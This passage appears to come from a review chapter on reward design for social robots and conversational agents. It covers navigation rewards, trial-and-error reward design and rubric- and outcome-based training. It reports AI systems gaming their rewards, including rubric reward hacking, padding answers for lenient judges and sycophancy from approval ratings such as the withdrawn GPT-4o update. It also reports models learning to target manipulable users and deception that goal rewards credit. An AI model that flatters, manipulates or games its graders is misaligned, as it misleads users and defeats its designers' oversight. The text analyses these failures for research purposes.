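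If simulated pedestrians react to the robot, it can also learn to push through and make everyone else give way, which the reward doesn't penalise. Wang and colleagues followed earlier researchers in preventing this by making the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, who avoid only one another, so the robot has to avoid them. This makes the robot more polite, but the politeness comes from a simulator that is unrealistic because real people do step aside.

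Kapoor and colleagues trained an agent on the reward with the 0.6-metre threshold, and it often stalled. In a simulated room with a table, a laptop and seven people, some of whom formed and left groups, the agent ran out of time on 53% of trips and stood still for an average of 81 of the 200 steps allowed per trip.

### A discomfort term learned from ratings

Kapoor and colleagues keep the goal bonus and collision penalty but replace the distance rule with a neural network trained on people's opinions of how much a robot disturbs those around it. Two of the researchers had earlier helped develop this network. Its score runs from 0 for extreme disturbance to 1 for none, and takes account of movement and of who is interacting with whom. At each step, the robot loses reward in proportion to how far the score falls below 1.

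In the same room, the results over 100 test trips were:

| Measure | Distance rule | Learned discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that ran out of time | 53% | 4% |
| Average steps to the goal | 162 | 67 |
| Trips with any collision | 13% | 1% |
| Closest distance to a person | 1.38 m | 1.74 m |
| Steps outside everyone's personal space (0.45 m) | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Total learned discomfort | −22.4 | −5.4 |

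The new agent did better by a factor of four on the measure in the last row, but it was trained to improve that measure. The measure also appears to be a total over each trip, and the other agent's trips lasted 2.4 times as long, so the difference per step is about 1.7-fold. The new agent also did better on the old distance-based discomfort measure, scoring −0.34 against −1.00, which is better evidence.

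People's opinions may not account for all of the improvement, because the two rewards also treat progress differently. Under the distance rule, a robot within 0.6 metres of someone receives the penalty instead of its usual reward for moving towards the goal, whereas under the learned version it receives both. The new agent is therefore always rewarded for moving towards the goal, which might explain some of the reduction in stalling. A fairer comparison would have added the old penalty to the reward for progress.

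The learned term did worse in some settings. In a room with one person, it raised the share of trips that ran out of time from 10% to 26%. In an intermediate setting, the agent collided with people on 6% of trips, compared with none under the distance rule. The discomfort network was trained partly on people's opinions, but nobody judged the robot's resulting behaviour. All of these tests were in simulation.

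### Preferences in place of a formula

Wang and colleagues replaced the whole reward with one learned from human judgments. Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, compared pairs of 15-second clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned from 1,500 of these comparisons a reward that predicted the raters' choices. Some clips were demonstrations in which the researchers steered the robot by keyboard, so that the raters would have examples of good driving to choose.

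With 15 simulated pedestrians, the robot trained on preferences spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 metres of someone. The best robot trained on the hand-written reward spent 25.1%, and it also took longer to arrive (38.7 seconds compared with 34.1). However, the hand-written reward penalises only distances below 0.2 metres, so robots trained on it had no incentive to avoid distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres, which the test counted as uncomfortable. This mismatch in thresholds may explain part of the gap.

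This study also tested a real robot with ten participants (average age 22), who walked across an open space while it moved between them. They didn't know which of three differently trained versions was controlling it. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot found the version trained on preferences and demonstrations more comfortable and natural. Participants who had stayed further away gave all three versions middling scores for comfort. One participant liked that the robot turned early to give him space, and another said that the version trained on a hand-written reward made him nervous and annoyed when it stopped suddenly.

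To protect the hardware, the researchers made the robot halt whenever it tried to turn by more than 90 degrees. Participants who reacted to those stops may therefore have been reacting to the same sharp turns seen in simulation, or partly to the safeguard itself. Ten young adults are also too few to show how a hospital patient or a child would feel. Even so, this is the only one of the three repairs whose results include the opinions of people who met the robot.

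### Modelling personal space

In August 2026, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon returned to a hand-written term but made it more gradual in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*. *Proxemics* is the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of the distances people keep from one another, which he divided into intimate, personal, social and public zones. Soualhi and colleagues give each pedestrian a field of discomfort that combines all four zones. With their settings, the field's value is about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 45 centimetres, 0.22 at one metre and 0.05 at 2.6 metres.

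The fields of everyone nearby combine into a map. The robot's social cost C is a weighted average of the map over the five metres around it, and its social reward at each step is

r = −15 × (C now − C one step earlier).

The robot loses points when it moves into a more uncomfortable position and regains them when it moves out. This is potential-based shaping with the discount factor left out. With the factor included, the shaping could speed up learning but would not make a fully trained robot more courteous.

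The missing factor leaves a small penalty for staying near people. Suppose C rises by 0.1 as the robot enters a crowd and falls again ten steps later. The robot loses 1.5 points, then regains 1.5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.36, for a net loss of 0.14, compared with the 10 points it earns for reaching the goal. The last step of a trip also has no social term, so a robot that collides never regains the points it lost while approaching. Any change in behaviour could come from these two effects or from training that stopped short of the optimum, and the experiments don't separate them.

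The weighted average also uses a broad bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3.3 metres, so one person's contribution to C falls by only about 4% when the robot moves from touching them to one metre away. The term therefore mostly measures how crowded the area is. This fits Soualhi and colleagues' description of robots taking wide routes around the edge of the crowd.

They tested the term in two existing navigation systems, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with 15 simulated pedestrians. In a corridor, adding the term raised AttnGraph's average closest distance to a person from 0.16 to 0.67 metres, counting only successful trips. Collision rates fell from 27% to 23% for AttnGraph and from 38% to 20% for MultiSoc, but these are still far too high for a real corridor. Raising the term's weight above 15 kept the robot further from people but eventually made it reach its goal less often.

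The experiments also included an older distance-based reward for comparison. When MultiSoc robots crossed a circle of pedestrians, this reward reduced successful trips from 88% to 81%. Although it was meant to keep the robots away from people, it left them slightly closer than having no social reward did, at 0.46 metres against 0.48.

Soualhi and colleagues also tested a field that followed each pedestrian's direction of motion, which is closer to Kapoor and colleagues' view that front and back differ. The circular field did better on most measures, and they suggest that it gives a smoother signal to learn from. But most of their social measures depend on distance regardless of direction, so they would barely capture the courtesy that a directional field is meant to add. No people judged the robots, and they leave a study of human preferences and tests on a real robot for future work.

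### When a simple designed term works

A short reward formula can still do well if it rewards the right thing. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) studied two drivers who meet on a road with room for only one. Each player had to cross a grid of two rows and six columns. The top row was the road, and the bottom row was a verge where a player could wait but not advance. Players gained 30 points for arriving, lost 1 for each step, and each lost 100 if they collided. Each of 446 people played once online against one of several agents.

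The researchers first recorded people playing against simple agents and used the data to estimate what a person would do in each position. They then calculated the best policy against this model for three different objectives:

| Agent's objective | Weight on its own score | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 1 | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Both scores equally | 0.5 | −2.35 | −4.09 |
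| Mostly the person's score | 0.13 | 15.87 | 17.12 |

The agent whose reward depended mostly on the person also earned the highest score for itself. All three agents used the same learned model of people, so the comparison shows the value of the social term but does not test whether an agent could do without the model. A trip without a collision earns at most about 25 points, so the averages mainly reflect how often the players crashed.

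The model predicted people's behavior poorly, and its errors hurt the selfish agent most. It predicted a score of 14.47 for that agent, about 20 points higher than the actual score. Shapira and Azaria reason that people depart from the model in ways that help themselves, so an agent that already values people's scores handles unexpected behavior better.

They set the weight to (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two players' scores in the recorded games. A weight of 0.13 corresponds to a correlation of 0.74, which is high because both players lose when they crash. With no weight on its own score, the agent pulled onto the verge and never left.

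On a scale from 1 to 7, people also rated the social agent less aggressive than the selfish one (3.30 against 4.82) and more generous (5.14 against 4.20), but less predictable (4.00 against 4.76). The social agent's reward did not specify who should give way. By contrast, a scripted agent that always gave way to avoid a collision scored −2.29. A designed reward can therefore leave the robot free to choose how it behaves, as long as the reward measures how the other person fares.

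Knowing what the other person wants is easy in a game, where the rules define each player's goal. A pedestrian has no visible score, and Shapira and Azaria acknowledge that their method needs one. They planned to test it next with people driving simulated cars, where mistakes would more closely resemble real ones.

The children's tutor that Gordon and colleagues built in 2016 shows how much harder this is with a real pupil. The equivalent of the other player's score would be what the child learned, but the tutor's reward covered only engagement and mood. That reward could still improve learning if children who enjoy lessons practise more. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much children learn from the adaptive robot and from a fixed one, since more smiles would show only that the robot had learned to increase its reward. A tutor's reward can also be tied more directly to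 learning. Akalin and Loutfi describe a class of social robots whose rewards depend on how well the person performs a task, which for a pupil might mean answering questions correctly a week later.

### How designers arrive at these rewards

Published driving rewards offer some evidence, since cars also have to share space with people. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for such rewards. One compares leaving the car parked with driving halfway to the destination and then crashing. Everyone would choose to stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards they could test scored the crash higher.

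Another check calculates the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected reward. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety is an unfair standard for it.

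The same check works on the navigation rewards. With 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, a robot that crashes on 80% of its trips and completes the rest scores the same on average as one that never moves, ignoring discounting and the penalties for closeness. In the other two studies, the goal bonus and the collision penalty are the same size, so the equivalent crash rate is 50%. Their rewards for progress towards the goal further favour moving over staying still.

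Designers set mild penalties for crashing because too large a penalty teaches an unskilled robot that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the robot improves. Either way, the final reward would be based on acceptable driving rather than the robot's early ability.

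All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the numbers. This catches obvious failures, such as driving in circles, but is less likely to catch a reward that limits how well the agent can perform. For example, a reward might keep a racing car in the centre of the track when the fastest line is elsewhere.

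For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, design a reward in an hour-long session. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

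A reward of one point for every step without hunger would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

The most common cause was that participants judged each moment separately. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave them rewards of 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step without eating. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

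The designer of a social robot makes the same mistake if she gives a smile 1 point, a neutral face 0 and a frown −1 because she would rank them in that order.

Designing a reward by trial and error also fits it to the algorithm used in the trials. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient definition of overfitting, because the rejected reward may have done worse with the other two.

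A larger computational test supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed the true task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (rank correlation 0.07). The study covers a single toy problem, but it suggests that a distance penalty copied from another laboratory's robot may not work as well under different training settings.

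Knox and colleagues would still allow some tuning. A designer can adjust hints that she keeps separate from the task reward, or change the task reward when the robot's behaviour teaches her something about what she wants. A follow-up, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), offers a way to check the result by measuring how well a reward's ranking of different behaviours agrees with a person's. The authors caution that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

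The robot can also take its reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, the robot allows for other goals she might have had and avoids risks. Booth and colleagues' results support this view, since many of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. A robot that had learned the 0.6-metre rule in open rooms could recognise that a full lift is different. But the cautious choice would probably be to wait for the next lift, so someone would still have to tell the robot that standing close is acceptable in a full one.

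## Conversational agents trained on ratings, rubrics and outcomes

It is much harder to write a formula for how good a conversation is than for how far a robot stays from a person. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) simulated a social network of language models and scored each simulated user by counting events such as the messages it exchanged and the likes its posts received. Part of the score is the share of a user's actions that are comments or direct messages, which counts a thoughtful reply and a pointless one equally. That suits a simulation meant to reproduce behaviour on social media, but an assistant trained on the same score would mostly learn to send messages. Designers of conversational agents therefore often have a language model read the conversation and grade it instead.

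### Crediting each remark

SOTOPIA is a collection of role-play scenarios with this kind of grading. Two agents talk, each with a private goal. In one scenario, a camper wants her friend to share the only blanket on a cold night. A language model then rates the conversation on seven dimensions. The main one is goal completion, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how far an agent achieved its goal.

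A single rating at the end is a sparse reward, because it doesn't indicate which remarks helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, therefore built a reward for each remark:

1. GPT-4o played both sides of conversations in 100 scenarios and rated each finished conversation for goal completion.
2. GPT-4o then reread the whole conversation and judged how much each of an agent's remarks had contributed, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. They multiplied this number by the rating.
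3. They did the same for two more dimensions, the relationship between the speakers and the knowledge gained, and averaged the three results.
4. They trained a reward model to predict these averages from the conversation so far, since the rest of the conversation doesn't exist yet when an agent is practising. A small language model then trained on the predictions.

The hindsight in the second step was essential. When GPT-4o judged remarks without seeing what came next, the trained agent scored 6.69 for goal completion on the hardest scenarios, no better than the 6.76 of a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. With hindsight, the agent scored 7.81.

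Those figures come from conversations with the imitating model. When GPT-4o was the other speaker instead, the agent scored 7.17 on the hard set of 14 scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90, while GPT-4o in the agent's role scored 6.97 and 8.19. Yu and colleagues call both results state of the art. That claim is too strong for the full set, because their comparison includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.42 and an earlier training method at 8.41. They mention a system that scored 7.50 on the hard set, but exclude it because it writes out long reasoning before each remark.

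The rewards for the remarks don't add up to the rating of the conversation. Suppose GPT-4o rates a conversation 9 and gives the agent's three remarks contributions of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The remarks get rewards of 9, 6 and 3, for a total of 18. Yu and colleagues also tried dividing the rating among the remarks, which in this example would give them 4.5, 3 and 1.5. That version scored 6.74, against 7.21 for the undivided one, when both used only the goal dimension. One possible reason is that the rating of a long conversation is split among more remarks, so the same good remark gets a smaller reward.

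If the agent maximised its total reward over a conversation, rewards that don't add up to a score for the whole conversation would encourage it to keep talking. Yu and colleagues avoided this by training the agent on one remark at a time. However, these rewards are not potential-based, so the remarks they favour are not guaranteed to lead to the best-rated conversations.

The trained agent did become more talkative, averaging 77 words per remark and about 20 turns per conversation, compared with 37 words and 14 turns for the imitating model. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that training hadn't reduced the agent to terse replies. The agent may also have learned that GPT-4o gives higher scores to long answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a language model's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and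 lists a preference for long answers among the biases.

### Whether more dimensions prevent hacking

Yu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded only for its goal will push for it at every turn and neglect the rapport that makes the goal achievable. They also argue that averaging several dimensions makes the reward model more robust and harder for the agent to exploit. The agent rewarded on all three dimensions scored 7.81, against 7.21 for the one rewarded on the goal alone. It also did better with each of five conversation partners and under each of five judges, so they conclude that it wasn't hacking its reward.

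These tests make it unlikely that the agent had learned the quirks of one particular model. They are weaker evidence against biases that language models share, and all ten partners and judges were language models. GPT-4o had also written the example conversations, scored the remarks and judged the main results. The best check is therefore the one with human raters, who read 28 conversations for each method:

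| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the two dimensions raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09, which is too small to mean much with 28 conversations. The full reward did improve on the earlier method in human ratings, but only by about half as much as in GPT-4o's ratings.

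Training on some dimensions can also worsen behavior on those left out of the reward. SOTOPIA rates how well an agent keeps its secrets on a scale from −10 to 0. On the full set, the imitating model scored −0.09 and the agent trained on the goal alone scored −0.06, but the agent trained on three dimensions scored −0.61. Two of the three other weightings that Yu and colleagues tried lowered the score below −1. The loss is small, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this kind of loss for anything a proxy omits. Adding more dimensions isn't a reliable fix. When Yu and colleagues added believability as a fourth dimension, goal completion on the hard set fell to 6.30, below the score of the model that had only imitated GPT-4o.

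Goal completion measures whether the agent achieves its own goal, so it can also reward deception. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help in a negotiation, and their scheme credits such a claim if it works. The relationship dimension discourages this only if the judge thinks the deception harmed the relationship. In Shapira and Azaria's driving game, by contrast, the most successful agent's reward depended mainly on the other player's score. Yu and colleagues list manipulation and deception among the risks of deploying agents like theirs, and recommend testing such agents with people.

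### Approval as the reward

An assistant meant to serve its user could be trained with the user's rating as its reward. The main danger is *sycophancy*, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines as giving answers that fit the user's beliefs or preferences even when they are false or lead to worse results. The survey classes sycophancy as reward hacking and considers reinforcement learning a primary cause.

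OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The case resembles the help desk's bonus for smiles, which dominated once its weight was too high. But because OpenAI had changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

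Williams and colleagues (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. According to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), the models learned to target the susceptible users when the models could see those users' traits. They did so even when only about 2% of users were susceptible, and they behaved well with everyone else. A designer who checked average satisfaction or read a few dozen conversations would probably not notice this targeting.

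*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* studies the case where the model has no such cue. It trains models to be empathetic by rewarding them for user satisfaction. Some of the users are at fault in the situation they describe and others are not. After training, the model is more likely to take a user's side in either case, but it can tell the two groups apart as well as before.

Both can be true. Suppose the model rates how justified each user seems from 0 to 10, and supports those above a threshold. A man who forgot his friend's birthday might be at 4, and a man whose friend forgot his might be at 8. With a threshold of 6, the model supports only the second man. Because both men leave happier if the model agrees with them, the reward lowers the threshold to 3 during training. The model then supports both, although it still rates them 4 and 8. Better perception wouldn't help, since the model already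 identifies who is at fault and the reward gives it no incentive to act on that.

Training models to be warm can have similar effects on their factual accuracy. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* cites Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that such training made models more likely to agree with users' false claims in emotional conversations.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to comfort people with a closely related reward, the emotion score of a simulated user. They argue that this score guards against reward hacking because the simulator computes it deterministically and a designer can interpret it, unlike the output of a learned reward model. A deterministic score has no noise, but it can still be biased. If the simulated user always cheers up when the model takes his side, the reward favours taking his side every time. An interpretable score makes this easier to discover if the designer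 looks for it. She could have the model talk to simulated users who are clearly in the wrong and count how often it tells them so. The large gain on the emotional-support benchmark doesn't show whether the model would tell them, because the benchmark measures how much better the simulated users feel.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* replaces an overall impression with a list of criteria. At the help desk, it might give three points for finding out why the account is locked, two for explaining how to recover it and one for being polite. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of points earned. A polite explanation without a diagnosis earns 3 of the 6 points, for a reward of 0.5. The designer can see exactly what she is rewarding, but she has to decide in advance what a good answer contains.

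In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to separate marking mistakes from faults in the rubric. Every 25 training steps, three leading language models checked the criteria that the marker had newly credited.

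With the weak marker, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong marker kept improving to the end. Rubrics therefore do not make over-optimisation inevitable, but the risk depends heavily on the marker, and the strong marker costs much more to run.

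Both markers made the same kinds of mistakes. The most common, at about a third of the cases, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, a marker might look for advice to change the password and sign out of other devices, but accept an answer that mentions only the password. In another fifth, the marker gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but never made the required claim.

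Using a stronger marker didn't correct the flaws in the rubric. Language models preferred the model trained with the strong marker when they judged answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric is over-prescriptive because it gives a short, correct answer a lower reward for leaving out listed items, even though that answer may serve the reader better. The judges without a rubric were still language models, so the comparison would be more convincing if patients or doctors had made it.

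*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in clinical consultations. Training raised the models' scores for covering the expected points but lowered their scores on physicians' criteria. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference came from what it checked. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and another preferred it in nearly all.

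These results also bear on the argument that scoring several dimensions reduces reward hacking, since a rubric has many criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) grouped the criteria by the quality they measure and found that some qualities got worse as the total score rose. The model favoured qualities that many criteria covered. Suppose eight of ten points are for completeness and one is for accuracy. A model that adds three claims, one of them false, might gain three points for completeness and lose one for accuracy.

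Xia and colleagues therefore compare answers on each quality separately, so that a quality with eight criteria can't outweigh a quality with one. To find qualities that the rubric omits, they use overall judgements of which answer is better. In tests on chat, science and medicine, they report that the separate comparisons made improvement steadier and that the overall judgements generally led to better answers. Which qualities the designer includes and how she combines them seem to matter more than how many there are.

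*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some rubric criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This makes any particular criterion harder to exploit, but the model still gets no reward for a quality that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

Designers can also watch for problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from a different family of models score the same answers as the training judge. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In every run, this likelihood peaked within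 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked. A designer could stop training when the likelihood peaks, though the signal wouldn't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

### Checking the plan

A designer can also judge a conversation by its outcome, ignoring how it sounds. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* with HICO-Bench, a set of 180 everyday scenarios in which two language models have to agree on a plan, such as how to split a repair bill or when to meet.

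In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. If she can, she should present and Leo should review one of her slides; otherwise, Leo should present. An immediate offer to take over sounds supportive but is the wrong plan if Maya can present.

Every scenario comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both, so Leo fails one version if he always offers to take over. After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan it thinks they agreed on. A program checks that the records match and that the plan meets both people's private conditions. It accepts any plan that meets them, such as any time slot when both are free, so it is less prescriptive than τ-bench, which accepts only one final database state. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan,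 so that Leo can't, for example, approve extra work by claiming authority he doesn't have. A task counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

Across thirteen language models, 36% of the conversations rated 8 or more out of 10 for goal completion failed the task. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash had similar average ratings, 9.61 and 9.54, but Luna succeeded in 52% of tasks and Gemini in 82.5%. The program's check accounts for less than half of that difference, since Luna passed it on 74% of tasks and Gemini on 87%. The rest comes from the language model that checked the conversations, which passed 57% of Luna's and 87% of Gemini's.

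The same language model, Qwen3.8-Max, had also given the ratings, so the same judge was much more critical when it had to look for specific faults and quote evidence than when it gave an overall score. Its strictness also affects the success rates. On a sample of 240 conversations from smaller models, it passed 30%, while a second judge passed 40%.

Ranking the thirteen models by average goal rating still gives an order similar to ranking them by success, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The ratings are less reliable for single conversations, which is a problem because an agent learns from single conversations during training. In HICO-Bench, ratings and outcomes diverge. The rubric experiments suggest that training on ratings could widen the gap, but Kang and colleagues didn't train any agent on the ratings to test this.

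### Moving credit between turns

Kang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the outcomes. A conversation received a reward of 0.8 if the plan passed the program's check and 0.2 if the conversation passed the language model's check. Since this reward arrives only at the end, they developed Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO) to spread it over the turns.

After each turn, the researchers ask the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The conversation's state gets a potential of 0.25 if that plan would work. Once the private fact has come out, the potential increases by another 0.10 if the plan the agent formed in the scenario's other version would not work in this one, since this shows that the agent has adapted its plan to the fact. For each turn before the last, the agent receives the change in potential as credit. For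 the last turn, it receives the final reward minus the credit already given.

Suppose Leo first assumes that he will take over, then learns from Maya whether she can attend, and finally records the right plan for a reward of 1. If Maya can attend, his assumption is wrong, and his three turns earn 0, 0.35 and 0.65. If she can't, his assumption is right, and the turns earn 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The total is 1 in both cases because the potential starts and ends at zero and the terms in between cancel. There is no discounting, but the conversations have a limited number of turns, so the agent can't prolong them forever.

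PaCPO also gives Leo the same credit whether he asks Maya about her plans or she mentions them unprompted. A designer who knows that Leo needs information might instead give him a point for each question he asks, but that reward would favour asking even when Maya has already told him her plans.

Training with PaCPO raised the success rate on the 240 test tasks from 20.4% to 28.3% (68 successes). Two standard algorithms that received the whole reward at the end, PPO and GRPO, reached 25.0% (60 successes) and 26.3% (63 successes). Each figure comes from a single training run, so PaCPO's lead over GRPO could easily be luck. When each model talked to a copy of itself instead of a fixed partner, PaCPO's lead over PPO shrank to 1.1 percentage points.

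Most of the improvement was in the conversations. The share of conversations that passed the language model's check rose from 25.8% to 35.4%. The share of plans that passed the program's check rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%, which GRPO also achieved. In one test, two people had to share a table at different times. The untrained model wrongly told its partner that their times overlapped, and the partner accepted this, yet both recorded a workable plan. The trained model pointed out a four-minute gap between their times.

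The average goal rating also rose, from 7.47 to 7.83, although it wasn't part of the reward. Two expert reviewers compared 24 pairs of conversations on how well the model helped its partner. They preferred the trained model in eight pairs and the untrained one in five, rated the two similar in three, and judged both inadequate in the other eight.

### What a checked outcome leaves out

Outcomes can be hard to learn from even when they measure the right thing. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote. Progress was erratic when the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on how well the model guesses roles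 and argues, and on how everyone else votes, so it is weak evidence of which of the model's remarks were good.

More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded one model for working out which team each Avalon player was on, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. This reward targets a skill without prescribing how to use it, and the researchers could check the answers against the true roles. The work is preliminary, and one of the paper's curves is a placeholder for an unfinished run.

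Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for changing how other players voted, and some of the models learned to do it. Bluffing is part of these games, so the reward is reasonable there. But a help-desk robot rewarded for changing people's minds might persuade them that their problem can wait.

Even an outcome that is easy to learn from measures only what someone wrote into the check. In the scenario with Maya, the program compares the plan with the conditions on her role card, and the language model checks for false claims, repetition and contradictions. Neither check covers how Leo treats her. He could sigh, remark that she always leaves things to the last minute, then agree to review her slide and still pass both checks. Maya might also ask for a review when a rehearsal would help her more, but the card defines the review as the right answer.

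Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a feasible plan may not be socially appropriate. They note that emotional support and many relationships have no well-defined final outcome, and warn against imposing unsuitable formal objectives on them. For the slide review, a designer could add a condition about courtesy, but she would first have to find out what people like Maya consider courteous.

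## Learning the reward from people instead of writing it

A designer who doesn't know what visitors consider courteous can let the robot learn it from them. She no longer has to set a distance of 0.6 metres or a number of points per smile. But she still chooses who teaches the robot, what it can observe and how it interprets what people do, and any of these choices can exclude good behaviour. For example, in the navigation study that replaced a written reward with people's preferences, all ten raters studied or worked in robotics.

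### Training by praise

The most direct method is for a person to watch the robot and reward it as it acts. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, did this with a robot called Nexi and a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer held a remote control with one button worth 1 and another worth −1. The software then worked in three steps:

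1. It spread each button press over what Nexi had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
2. It learned to predict how much reward each action would earn in each situation.
3. It chose the action with the highest predicted reward and ignored anything that might follow.

Nexi learned five behaviours from the same software, and only the trainer's conduct changed between them. One was to approach an object that the trainer moved around and stop about two feet away, roughly the distance people keep in conversation. Nobody wrote that distance into a formula. However, the software received only the object's distance and direction, so praise could not have taught the robot to stay further from someone on the phone. Knox was the only trainer and knew how the software worked, but some of his early sessions still failed, most often because he hadn't noticed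 that the robot had lost track of the object.

People who don't know the software use praise in ways it wasn't designed to handle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages, which they could attach to particular objects. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to use next. The algorithm credited the reward to whatever the robot had just done. On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise from the start, before the robot was behaving correctly. All but one person still managed to teach the task, so these mismatches slowed or confused the learning but didn't prevent it.

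### How praise can create a loop

Suppose a trainer is teaching the help-desk robot to reset passwords. She gives it 1 for asking to see a student's card, 1 for completing the reset, which ends the visit, and −0.5 for clearing the form and starting again. With γ = 0.99 per step, asking for the card and then resetting the password earns 1.99, while asking, clearing the form and asking again forever earns about 25. The trainer meant −0.5 as "don't do that", but a robot that maximises praise will keep clearing the form because each time it loses 0.5 it can then earn another 1.

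In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people create such loops. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The participants' feedback ranged from a mild shock, scored as −1, to treats, scored as 1. The researchers added up the feedback for a six-step loop that went along part of the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day, 24 of them still rewarded the loop overall, although the average had fallen to 0.67. Some seemed to be weaning the dog off rewards.

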